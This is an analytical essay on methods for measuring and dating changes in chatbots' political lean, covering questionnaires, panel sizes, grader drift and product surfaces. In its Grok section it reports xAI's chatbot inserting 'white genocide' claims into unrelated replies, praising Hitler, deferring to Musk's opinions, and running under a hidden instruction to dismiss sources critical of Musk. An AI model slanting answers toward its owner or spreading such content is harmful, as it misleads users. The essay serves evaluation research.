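Most of the political studies use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. The respondent agrees or disagrees with each one, strongly or mildly, with no neutral option. The test then scores the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, with negative numbers for left and libertarian.

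In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave the test 100 times to the March 2023 snapshot of each model. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, and GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. The difference was easy to detect, since a random GPT-4 run would be further to the right on the economic axis than a random GPT-3.5 run about 91% of the time. Weber and colleagues still called the reduction in bias negligible, because both models remained well inside the libertarian-left quarter.

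Part of the difference may reflect less emphatic answers rather than a political change. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 31% of the statements and GPT-4 for only 3%, while each agreed, strongly or mildly, with 37%. These shares appear to include runs in which the model was instructed to play a political role, so they are only a rough guide to its ordinary answers. If a strong answer counts twice as much as a mild one, and GPT-4 took the same side as GPT-3.5 on every statement but more mildly, its scores would be about 21% closer to zero. The actual scores were 18% and 22% closer. The weights are an assumption, so this is not proof, but less emphatic answers alone could have produced a shift of about the observed size.

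The role-playing runs also show that a maker could create a slant with just an instruction. When Weber and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as someone on the authoritarian right, its economic score went from −5.40 to +3.06, a shift about seven times the difference between the two models.

Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *"Turning Right"?*, ran a larger study, with over 3,000 runs of an adapted Political Compass Test on several versions of ChatGPT. They used bootstrapping to estimate how much an average score could vary by chance. The newer versions were still in the libertarian-left quadrant, but there was a statistically significant shift to the right over time. Liu and colleagues controlled for the language of the test and for interaction with users, and could not link the shift directly to changes in the training data. They also warned that they could not isolate every outside influence.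 Gizmodo reported that the shift was larger in GPT-3.5, which had more contact with users, than in GPT-4, but two model families are too few to conclude that users caused the shift.

Bootstrapping accounts only for the randomness of the answers, which adds little uncertainty after thousands of runs. It doesn't show whether the 62 statements measure politics well, or whether a shift on them would also appear on other questions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) points out that researchers using such tests have reached different results with different prompts, and that most of them force the model to choose from fixed options. It also finds that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. If the test exaggerates the earlier version's bias more than the later version's, it also exaggerates the shift.

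Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, tried to make the design more systematic. They specify each model version by its dated identifier, so that others can repeat the test on the same version, and give the questionnaires with several different prompts, so that a result does not depend on one wording. In 4,000 answers, they found clear political differences between versions of ChatGPT, with the newer ones less left-leaning. The newer versions still gave answers typical of a progressive personality on psychological tests.

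All three political studies found that newer OpenAI models were closer to the centre. These findings are not fully independent, because four of the five people who wrote the 2026 framework also worked on the 2024 study, and all three studies tested the same company's models. Their agreement is good evidence that versions of ChatGPT answer political questionnaires differently, but weaker evidence that the models' political lean changed, rather than their emphasis or willingness to answer.

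### What two or three dates can support

If a chatbot is sampled on only two dates and the rates differ by more than chance allows, the confidence set for the onset is the whole interval between those dates. The fall in GPT-4's willingness to answer survey questions was too large to need a statistical test. But even with a million questions, Chen and colleagues could not have determined whether it began in April or May, because the likelihood is the same for every onset date between the two samples.

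Testing on a third date divides the bracket in two and gives a first indication of whether the change was sudden or gradual. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers repeatedly over 2023. On a reading-comprehension test, its score out of 100 fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April. Across all the tasks, the notable changes came between March and April and between June and July, with little movement in April and May. Comparing only March with July would have merged these changes into one difference with a four-month bracket. On an emotion-recognition test, the score rose from 24.9 in June to 28.9 in July and fell back to 25.1 by September, so sampling only in June and September would have missed the rise.

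Whether a four-point shift is real depends on how much the score varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues, states its measurement resolution. The closest published example it gives of a test on an unchanged model is the pair of repeat runs that gave 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such a baseline, an analyst cannot tell an additional change-point from an unusually noisy month.

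When a study compares model versions, the two versions that bracket a shift may have been available at the same time. Weber and colleagues used snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with identifiers for 1 March and 14 March 2023. Both models were on offer that month, GPT-3.5 for free and GPT-4 to subscribers, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a shift to the right within 13 days. A person who used only the free version that month would have noticed no shift, and a subscriber could have switched between the two at will.

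### Snapshots and unpinned names

With dated snapshots, a researcher can compare two versions of a model while keeping everything else the same. The researcher can run both versions on one day, shuffle the answers together, and give them to a grader who doesn't know which version wrote which. Usually nobody can recover what an earlier chatbot would have said to a new question, but while a snapshot remains available, researchers can ask it. For example, they can give the March version a better set of questions written in June. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months.

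However, comparing snapshots shows only how two releases differ, not what ChatGPT users received on a given day, such as 10 May 2023. OpenAI may have moved users to the new version before or after the date in its identifier, or moved some earlier than others. It may also have served intermediate versions that it never offered as snapshots, a serious possibility given how often GPT-4o changed. Snapshots accessed through the API also lack the chatbot's system prompt, so comparing them could completely miss an owner-favouring slant like the one Lehr and colleagues found in the web interface.

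The alternative is to sample an *unpinned* model name, one without a date, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. This approach is closer to the experience of people whose software used that name, and it dates the change to a period of about two months.

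But nobody can repeat the first half of such a comparison. If a reader suspects that the panel was one-sided or that the grader made mistakes, researchers can regrade the saved answers, but they can no longer ask the earlier model a better question. It is also harder to say which part of the system changed.

A researcher who can afford it could run the panel on both the unpinned name and a dated snapshot on every sampling date. If both scores move together, the first causes to suspect are the grader, the way the panel was run, and the provider's infrastructure. If only the unpinned name's score moves, something specific to that name has probably changed, since the snapshot's steady score shows that the panel is stable. The onset can still only be placed somewhere between the two sampling dates.

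Release dates help identify the most likely onset days inside that bracket. In *Changing Tunes*, which put political questions to models from three companies every week, shifts often coincided with new versions. But a new version may not reach a particular user on its release date, as Vasilyev's experience with Mistral shows, in which case that date is not the onset for that user.

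## Choosing prompts and sample sizes, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot's political score depends on how the questions are asked, as well as on the date and version tested. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of how questions are asked by giving the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test to up to ten models, including two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied the wording and the answer format while keeping the temperature at zero.

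Of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed, 10 had told the model to pick one of the test's four options. They first removed that instruction. Three of the four OpenAI models then gave no usable answer to any statement, and the fourth gave only one. In 95% of a sample of the unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it set out arguments for both sides. When they put the instruction back, GPT-3.5 chose an option for at least 80% of the statements. GPT-4 almost never did, even when told that the user would otherwise lose their job.

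Next they tried ten ways of asking for an opinion. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The 1.7-point economic shift is larger than the 1.2-point difference Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

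Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement went the other way, so much of the difference may be a general tendency to disagree in essays. They advise researchers to test the kinds of requests users make, vary the wording, and limit their claims to the setting they tested.

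### What later studies found

The direction of a chatbot's political lean has been more consistent across methods than its size. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four methods: comparing a model's language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, judging its policy recommendations, measuring its tone towards public figures, and giving it political tests. All four showed that most chatbots leaned left, to varying degrees.

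*Only a Little to the Left* tested each statement in three forms, one of which reversed its politics, and combined these with ten openings. A model that agreed with both a statement and its reverse did not count as leaning either way. Even so, the measured bias often changed from one kind of prompt to another.

Repeating the same prompt makes much less difference. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each. On most axes, over 90% of the variation in scores was between models rather than between repeat runs. They used a standard prompt, so the results don't show how much wording matters. They also don't establish what the questionnaires measure. The Political Compass Test's social axis had almost no correlation (0.05) with another test's authority axis, but a much stronger one (−0.64)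 with cultural progressivism. A shift on the social axis may therefore have little to do with views on state power.

Questions about concrete events may give steadier answers. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations about presidential actions every day for a month, and 94% of all scores were within one point of the median for that action. All five gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. But Vasilyev used a single English prompt, so the study can't show whether a paraphrase would have changed the scores. Scores for a few actions also varied widely. For example, the expanded parole and asylum admissions under Biden got a positive score in 54% of answers, a negative one in 29% and a zero in 17%.

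OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 open questions instead of multiple choice. The questions cover 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3, an older reasoning model, scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

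These levels are hard to interpret. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either. OpenAI also defined the standard, chose the questions and supplied the grader. When it applied the same method to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

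### Why a disputed score can still date a change

Dating requires much less of a panel than measuring does. Suppose the measured score on date $t$ is the chatbot's true lean $\theta_t$ plus an error $b$ that comes from the wording, the answer format and the grader. If the error is the same on both dates, it cancels:

$$(\theta_2+b)-(\theta_1+b)=\theta_2-\theta_1.$$

Two researchers may disagree about whether GPT-3.5 belongs at −1.5 or −3.2. If each sticks to one prompt wording for a year and the model then moves a point to the right, both will see the move on the same date.

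The error can change, however. An instruction to pick an option worked on GPT-3.5 and failed on GPT-4, so a panel that relied on it could show a sharp step when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5. The step would correctly date a real change in the chatbot, but it would not be a change in political lean. Using several wordings on every date helps to separate the two, because a shift that appears under all of them at once is more likely to be a change in the opinions themselves.

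A fixed panel also can't date a change that happens outside it. During Vasilyev's month, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it said August 2026. The company had apparently served a different model or configuration under the same name. On those days, Sonnet rated a set of 15 hypothetical reforms as less effective and less contested, and its comments were about 16% longer. The average size of its scores for the presidential actions barely changed, although zeros became about twice as common, so tracking only that average would have missed the change.

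OpenAI similarly found that its models were close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, most strongly on charged liberal ones. A panel of politely worded questions could therefore miss a change in how a chatbot responds to angry users. It would also miss changes in other languages or on issues that arose after it was written.

Researchers can add questions later, but they should keep the new ones as a separate series. If a panel of 40 prompts has a slant rate of 10%, and somebody replaces ten of them with topical prompts on which the rate has always been 40%, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 17.5% with no change in the chatbot.

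A very broad panel is less likely to miss a change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) combined 573 questions with 22 prompt variations and put the resulting 12,000-plus queries to 12 models almost daily for about four months. But testing more questions also makes false findings more likely. Even if nothing had changed, testing each of the 573 questions at the 5% level would be expected to flag about 29 by chance. It is better to choose one main outcome in advance and treat the individual questions as clues to what changed.

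### A panel for owner-favouring answers

Political questionnaires seldom mention the chatbot's owner, so measuring an owner-favouring slant requires a separate panel of questions. A simple design is to write each question twice, changing only the company's name from the owner to a rival. For example, a user might say that their office has used a company's assistant for a year, that it gave a client the wrong tax deadline last week, and that the office is wondering whether to switch. Because both versions give the same facts, real differences between the companies' products have less influence on the advice.

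The outcome is the difference between the two rates of favourable answers:

$$d=p_{\text{owner}}-p_{\text{rival}}.$$

If the chatbot advises staying with the owner's product in 45% of answers and with the rival's in 30%, the difference, $d$, is 15 points. If a later version of the chatbot advises everyone to stay 10 points more often, both rates rise and $d$ stays the same. Taking the difference also removes much of the effect of a lenient grader. The two versions of the prompt should run on the same day, in alternating order, so that any temporary fault affects both.

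The difference may still partly reflect the companies' reputations. One way to check is to give the same prompt pairs to the rival's chatbot. If both chatbots favour the same company by 15 points, its reputation is a more likely explanation than ownership. It is better to compare the owner with several rivals, because a chatbot may treat a famous competitor differently from an obscure one. Reputation matters less when estimating the date a slant began, because it usually changes slowly, but the answers of a chatbot that searches the web could change overnight after bad news about its owner.

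Refusals need their own column. Consider these invented results:

| Company in the prompt | Advises staying | Advises switching | Declines to advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Rival | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The chatbot advises staying with its owner 20 percentage points less often than it advises staying with the rival, which makes it look harsher on its owner. But it also advises switching away from its owner 20 points less often, which makes it look kinder. Among the answers that give any advice, 60% favour staying with the owner and 56% favour staying with the rival, a small difference. The clearest pattern is that the chatbot avoids the question more often when its owner has made the mistake, and a single score would hide this.

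Refusals on this scale are realistic. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, an account of models' answers about the 2024 US election, found that "Other" or "Unsure" often made up more than 40% of answers to questions about candidates' traits. The share varied between models, so replacing one model with another could change the share suddenly.

### How many answers a comparison needs

The number of answers depends mainly on the size of the change. Let the slant rate be $p_0$ before and $p_1$ after, with average $\bar p$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real change of this size four times out of five, the number of independent answers needed on each side is

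$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

For a rise from 10% to 20%, the top of the fraction is about 1.99 and the bottom is 0.01, so each side needs about 199 answers. Other changes need very different numbers:

| Slant rate before | Slant rate after | Answers needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 27 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
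| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,841 |

A matched panel needs more answers because it compares two differences, each with its own noise. Suppose the chatbot gives favourable answers 20% of the time for both companies, and the owner's rate then rises to 30%. Tracking only the owner's rate would take about 294 answers on each side to detect this rise. Detecting the same rise in $d$ takes about 542 answers for each company on each side, or 1,084 per side. In return, the panel protects against shifts that affect both companies equally.

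#### Prompts as a sample, or as the target

These figures assume that the answers are independent, but 20 answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. The within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if every prompt has the same slant rate, and 1 if some prompts always get a slanted answer and the rest never do. With $m$ answers to each prompt, each answer carries $1/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ times as much information about questions in general as an independent answer would.

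Take 40 prompts asked 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 800 answers are worth 800/6.7, or about 119 independent ones. The same calculation for other designs shows why new prompts are more useful than repeats:

| Prompts | Answers to each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 119 |
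| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 130 |
| 160 | 5 | 800 | 364 |

However many times one repeats the 40 prompts, they will never be worth more than 40/0.3, or about 133 independent answers.

This calculation suits the claim "this chatbot gives slanted answers to 15% of questions about elections", where the 40 prompts represent all the questions people might ask. The claim is uncertain mainly because another researcher would have written a different set of 40.

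A claim about the panel itself, such as "this chatbot's answers to these 40 questions changed", is easier to support because it doesn't depend on how the chatbot would have answered other questions. Differences between prompts are present on both dates and cancel, leaving only the randomness of the answers to each prompt. The variance is $1-\rho$ times that of independent answers, so with $\rho = 0.3$, 800 answers give the same precision as about 1,143 independent ones (800/0.7). At a slant rate of 15%, the standard error of one date's result is about 1.1 points for a claim about the panel, compared with 3.3 points if the panel is treated as a sample of possible questions.

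A before-and-after comparison can also estimate the change across questions in general, and its precision then depends mainly on how much the change varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the average rate rises from 10% to 20% because five of the 40 prompts jump from 10% to 90% and the other 35 stay the same. The average for this panel has certainly changed. But the estimated rise for questions in general would be 10 points, give or take about 8, because it depends on how common questions like those five are. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would not remove that uncertainty. If all 40 prompts had risen by 10 points, the general claim would be much safer.

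A claim about a few specific questions is usually enough to date a change. An abrupt change in a chatbot's answers to five questions can still be dated, as long as the report lists those questions and doesn't present the answers as the chatbot's politics as a whole.

### Dividing a budget between dates

Suppose a budget covers 800 answers over 120 days. A study could collect 100 answers on each of 8 dates, about 17 days apart, or 10 answers on each of 80 dates, about a day and a half apart. Siegmund's approximation, which put the size of a 95% set at about 12 divided by the squared step size, allows a rough comparison. The last column assumes that the slant rate also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that this variation affects all of a day's answers together.

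| Plan | Rise from 15% to 50% | Rise from 15% to 25% | Same small rise, with daily disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dates of 100 answers | 17 days | 33 days | 84 days |
| 80 dates of 10 answers | 3 days | 29 days | 34 days |

The frequent plan is far better for a large step. A hundred answers are more than enough to tell 15% from 50%, so the first plan wastes most of them and can't date the onset more precisely than its 17-day gap. The two plans are nearly equal for a small step, because both need about 190 answers to locate the change, which takes about a month.

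Daily disturbances make bunching samples on one date much worse. If an unusual configuration is serving requests that day, a hundred answers will measure its effect very precisely but won't show what is normal for the period, which requires samples from other days. Spreading samples across dates helps less when a disturbance lasts for several days, as with Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, because neighbouring dates share it.

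The analysis also has to allow for these disturbances. Vasilyev tested significance by shuffling whole days instead of individual scores. The comparison of Mistral before and after its switch therefore used 14 days against 16, even though there were 2,400 scores for presidential actions. Five of the eight quantities compared still had no overlap between the two periods.

A researcher with 40 prompts who can collect only ten answers a day can accidentally create disturbances by asking a different ten prompts each day. At a slant rate of 15% and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the choice of prompts alone would move the daily rate by about 5 points, as much as the disturbance in the table. Asking the same ten prompts every day avoids this but covers fewer topics. A compromise is to run all 40 every fourth day.

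If grading costs more than collecting, researchers can save a full panel every day but grade only some dates at first. The grader starts with the earliest and latest dates. If their scores differ clearly, the grader scores a date in the middle, then keeps halving the interval that contains the change. For one large, lasting step, about seven rounds are enough to search 120 days. The method can go wrong if the rate rises and falls several times, so it is used to find the approximate date of a change before grading every date around it.

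### A false onset from an updated grader

A new grader can make an unchanged chatbot appear to develop a slant. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers are slanted. The old grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so the reported rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 12.5%. The new grader catches 95% of the slanted answers and wrongly flags 12% of the others, which raises the reported rate to 20.3%. If the old grader had stayed and the true rate had doubled to 20%, the reported rate would have been almost the same, at 20.0%.

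The remedy is to save every answer in full, not just its score, and to rescore the whole archive with one grader whenever the grader changes. Rescoring works best in one batch, with the dates hidden and the answers shuffled, because a company can update a grader such as GPT-5 thinking. A dated snapshot of the grader is safer than an unpinned model name, and a downloaded open model is safer still.

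Even a single grader can treat two versions of a chatbot differently. After Mistral's switch, its average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, and a grader may find more to flag in text three times as long. Some graders also discard answers they can't classify. *Only a Little to the Left* got accurate results from an automatic classifier by dropping every answer on which the classifier was less than 90% confident, about a third of the total. If a new chatbot version wrote vaguer answers, such a classifier would drop more of them, and the rate among the remaining answers could change for that reason alone.

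Human checks can reveal these problems if they cover answers from before and after the suspected onset. Röttger and colleagues used a GPT-4 snapshot to judge whether free-text answers agreed with a statement, and compared its judgements with human labels on 100 answers from each of two models. It matched the human labels on 99% of answers from one model and 100% from the other. But agreement is fairly easy to judge, and a grader would probably do worse at detecting subtle favouritism.

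### A false onset from a different product surface

Companies offer their models in several ways, including through a consumer app, through an API, and with or without web search. If early samples come from one of these versions and later samples from another, the difference between the samples can look like the start of a slant.

A study from October 2026 found a large difference between chatbots' answers through the API and in their consumer versions. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races for Congress and governor. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the researchers used the API and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in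 97%. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to recommend anyone when asked the same direct question.

OpenAI objected that the API test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. Whoever is right about ordinary users, app and API answers can't form a single time series. Someone with refusals saved from the Grok app in August and API answers from October would see a jump from no recommendations to 92% Republican, even if neither the app nor the API had changed.

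The study also compared the models with and without web search. At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh ran 30 of the races with search disabled:

| Model, without search | Republican | Democrat | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 24 | 5 |

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights and that Grok's comes from its search terms and sources. The evidence for GPT is fairly good. Without search, it chose the Democrat in 24 of the 25 races where it made a choice (96%), almost the same rate as with search. The evidence for Grok is weaker, because its Republican lean disappeared mainly when it stopped choosing. It made only three choices, all Democrats, which are too few to show which way it would lean if it chose more often. Even with a 63% chance of picking a Republican each time, it would pick three Democrats in a row about 5%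 of the time. IBTimes UK reports that the models were given the candidates' names in this test, so the prompt may have changed along with the search setting.

Refusing may be a reasonable response to missing information. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, point out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current information about a race from the pages it finds. In the main Convovo test, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. Saving the search terms and cited pages with each answer lets researchers check whether a shift began when such a page first appeared among the sources.

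Using the API doesn't remove every hidden instruction either. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every API request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens, which the researchers could neither see nor remove. That would be roughly 900 words of ordinary English. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) says that only some requests contained hidden instructions. These instructions might have nothing to do with politics, and could simply explain how to use the search tool.

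Providers usually report how many tokens each request used, because they charge by the token. A researcher can send the same prompt on every sampling date and record this number. If the hidden part of the request grew from 1,240 tokens to 1,400, the record would show when it changed, but not what the new text contained. A rewrite of the same length in tokens would not change the count.

Differences between studies can also create false onsets. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans judged Grok to be the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Compared with Convovo's 92%, this makes Grok appear to have swung from left to right in about a year, but the two results can't be used to date a swing. In the earlier study, people judged answers to contentious political questions, while the later one counted forced choices between candidates by a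 newer version of Grok with web search. Any of these differences could account for the apparent swing.

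## Grok in 2025 and the attempt to reconstruct earlier answers

Grok's answers changed abruptly several times in 2025, often in public view. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, offers Grok as an app and runs it as an account on Musk's social network X, where it replies to anyone who tags it. Users noticed the crudest changes within hours. It was much harder to work out how Grok had answered ordinary political questions before each change.

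### The incidents, February to July 2025

In February, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the line without approval and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Nolan calls the episode brief but does not say when it began.

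For several hours on Wednesday 14 May, Grok's X account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had only asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late the next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. PST. (California was on daylight time in May, so 3:15 a.m. PST would literally be 4:15 a.m. local time.) The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

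Two changes to Grok overlapped in early July 2025. xAI gave it a new system prompt, which told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the prompt to Monday 7 July, but a later New York Times analysis uses a version from 6 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update reactivated some outdated instructions on Grok's X account. The update was live for 16 hours, according to an xAI statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 8 July xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported, and froze the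 account that evening. Users could still talk to Grok on a private tab, according to KEYT.

The two changes came so close together that it is hard to tell which one caused a given answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article about users' complaints of a shift to the right appeared about nine hours after the code update and a day or two after the new prompt. Unless someone recorded the exact time of the reply, a complaint in the article could be about the effects of either change.

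By 11 July, xAI had also released a new model, Grok 4, which sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives an example in which a user asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The published system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. The behaviour depended on the wording of the question, and Grok compared a range of sources instead when asked whom "one" should support. AFP's own tests found that Grok mentioned Musk only for certain questions. A panel of impersonal questions could therefore have missed this owner-favouring tendency. On 15 July, xAI added an instruction that answers must not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

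### The New York Times reconstruction

In September 2025, the New York Times published an analysis of how Grok's answers had changed. Its reporters examined thousands of answers, according to New England Public Media (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that they put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API. Each time, they supplied one of xAI's earlier system prompts. They were trying to rebuild the May chatbot from its May instructions, so they did not need answers saved in May.

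| Version | What xAI had done | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Earlier prompt | Would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Withdrew that instruction for a time | Said there were "potentially infinite" genders |
| 11 July | Told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Said there were only two genders |

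On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times quoted by FlowingData. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that this was undone within days. The usual model of a single lasting change does not fit this sequence, though later methods allow for several changes in quick succession.

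The overall count is weaker evidence of a general shift to the right than it sounds. If 21 of the 41 questions moved right, the smallest possible majority, and 14 moved left, coin tosses for those 35 questions would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The division by subject is more informative. The reporters had thousands of answers, so they may also have had good evidence for the changes on individual questions, whatever those changes imply about Grok's politics in general. Some of the movement was a change in willingness to answer. On political violence, for example, Grok at first declined to take a side and later took one.

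The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Together with the differences between prompts, this is good evidence that the instructions could produce much of the slant. It is weaker evidence about which answers X users received on a given day, because that inference depends on two assumptions.

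#### The same model

The method assumes that the model behind the API matched the one on X at each date. Let $r(w,s)$ be the slant rate of a chatbot with weights $w$ and system prompt $s$. If both changed between two dates, the change that users experienced was

$$r(w_2,s_2)-r(w_1,s_1),$$

while a test that runs both prompts on one set of weights $w$ measures

$$r(w,s_2)-r(w,s_1).$$

Suppose the old model with the old prompt gave slanted answers 10% of the time, the new model with the old prompt 20%, and the new model with the new prompt 30%. Testing both prompts on the new model would show a rise of 10 percentage points, when the real rise was 20. This test could also overstate the rise, for example if the new model followed political instructions more closely than the old one.

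Archived prompts may not be enough to reconstruct Grok's answers from July 2025, because the underlying model may also have changed. Grok 4 was released during that month, and on 13 July xAI said it was working on a fix to the model itself to stop it from deferring to Musk. An archived prompt would not include such a fix. To reproduce Grok 4's searches, a researcher would also need to restore X as it was that week, including Musk's posts.

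#### Complete prompts

The method also assumes that xAI published everything it told Grok, and there is evidence against this. When xAI explained the "MechaHitler" posts, it quoted an instruction that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text is missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. He also notes that the company updated its public collection by hand, so an edit could go live without appearing there.

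A reconstruction from the published prompts would therefore omit the instructions that xAI blamed for the worst incident. Restoring them might not reproduce the earlier answers either, because xAI said they affected how the account interpreted users' posts, and a survey question sent through the API doesn't come with a thread of hostile posts. API requests can also contain hidden text, as Convovo found with Grok in 2026.

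The archive can help date a change more precisely than occasional sampling can. Answers generated with only the 16 May and 6 July versions of the prompt would place the change between them somewhere in a 51-day gap. A complete record of edits would narrow this to the day of the edit, if xAI started using each prompt when it published it. But the earliest version in the Times's examples dates from the day after xAI promised to publish its prompts, which is too late for the February and May incidents.

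### Why later answers cannot recover earlier ones

The reporters had to rebuild the old Grok because the current one's answers come from its present weights, system prompt, filters and search results. Unless one of these preserves the earlier state, those answers are not evidence of the earlier slant rate.

Suppose a researcher starts sampling after an incident and collects $n$ answers, of which $s$ are slanted. If $p_0$ is the slant rate before the incident and $p_1$ the rate now, the likelihood is

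$$L(p_0,p_1)=p_1^{\,s}(1-p_1)^{n-s}.$$

The earlier rate $p_0$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so every value of it fits the data equally well. If 30% of the answers are slanted, the 95% ranges are:

| Answers collected afterwards | Rate now | Rate before the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% to 39% | 0% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 29.1% to 30.9% | 0% to 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9% to 30.1% | 0% to 100% |

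Ten thousand answers collected after the incident are enough to estimate the later rate of slant to within about one percentage point. But they would fit equally well whether the chatbot had always slanted 30% of its answers or had never done so until the day before sampling began. Twenty answers saved from before the incident, none of them slanted, would be enough to show that the rate had risen.

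A researcher could estimate last month's rate from today's by assuming that chatbots usually stay the same from one week to the next. That assumption is sometimes sensible, but it is a poor one when the reason for investigating is a suspected change. Collecting more answers from the later period does not test it. Someone who starts out 70% sure that nothing changed will still be 70% sure after a million such answers.

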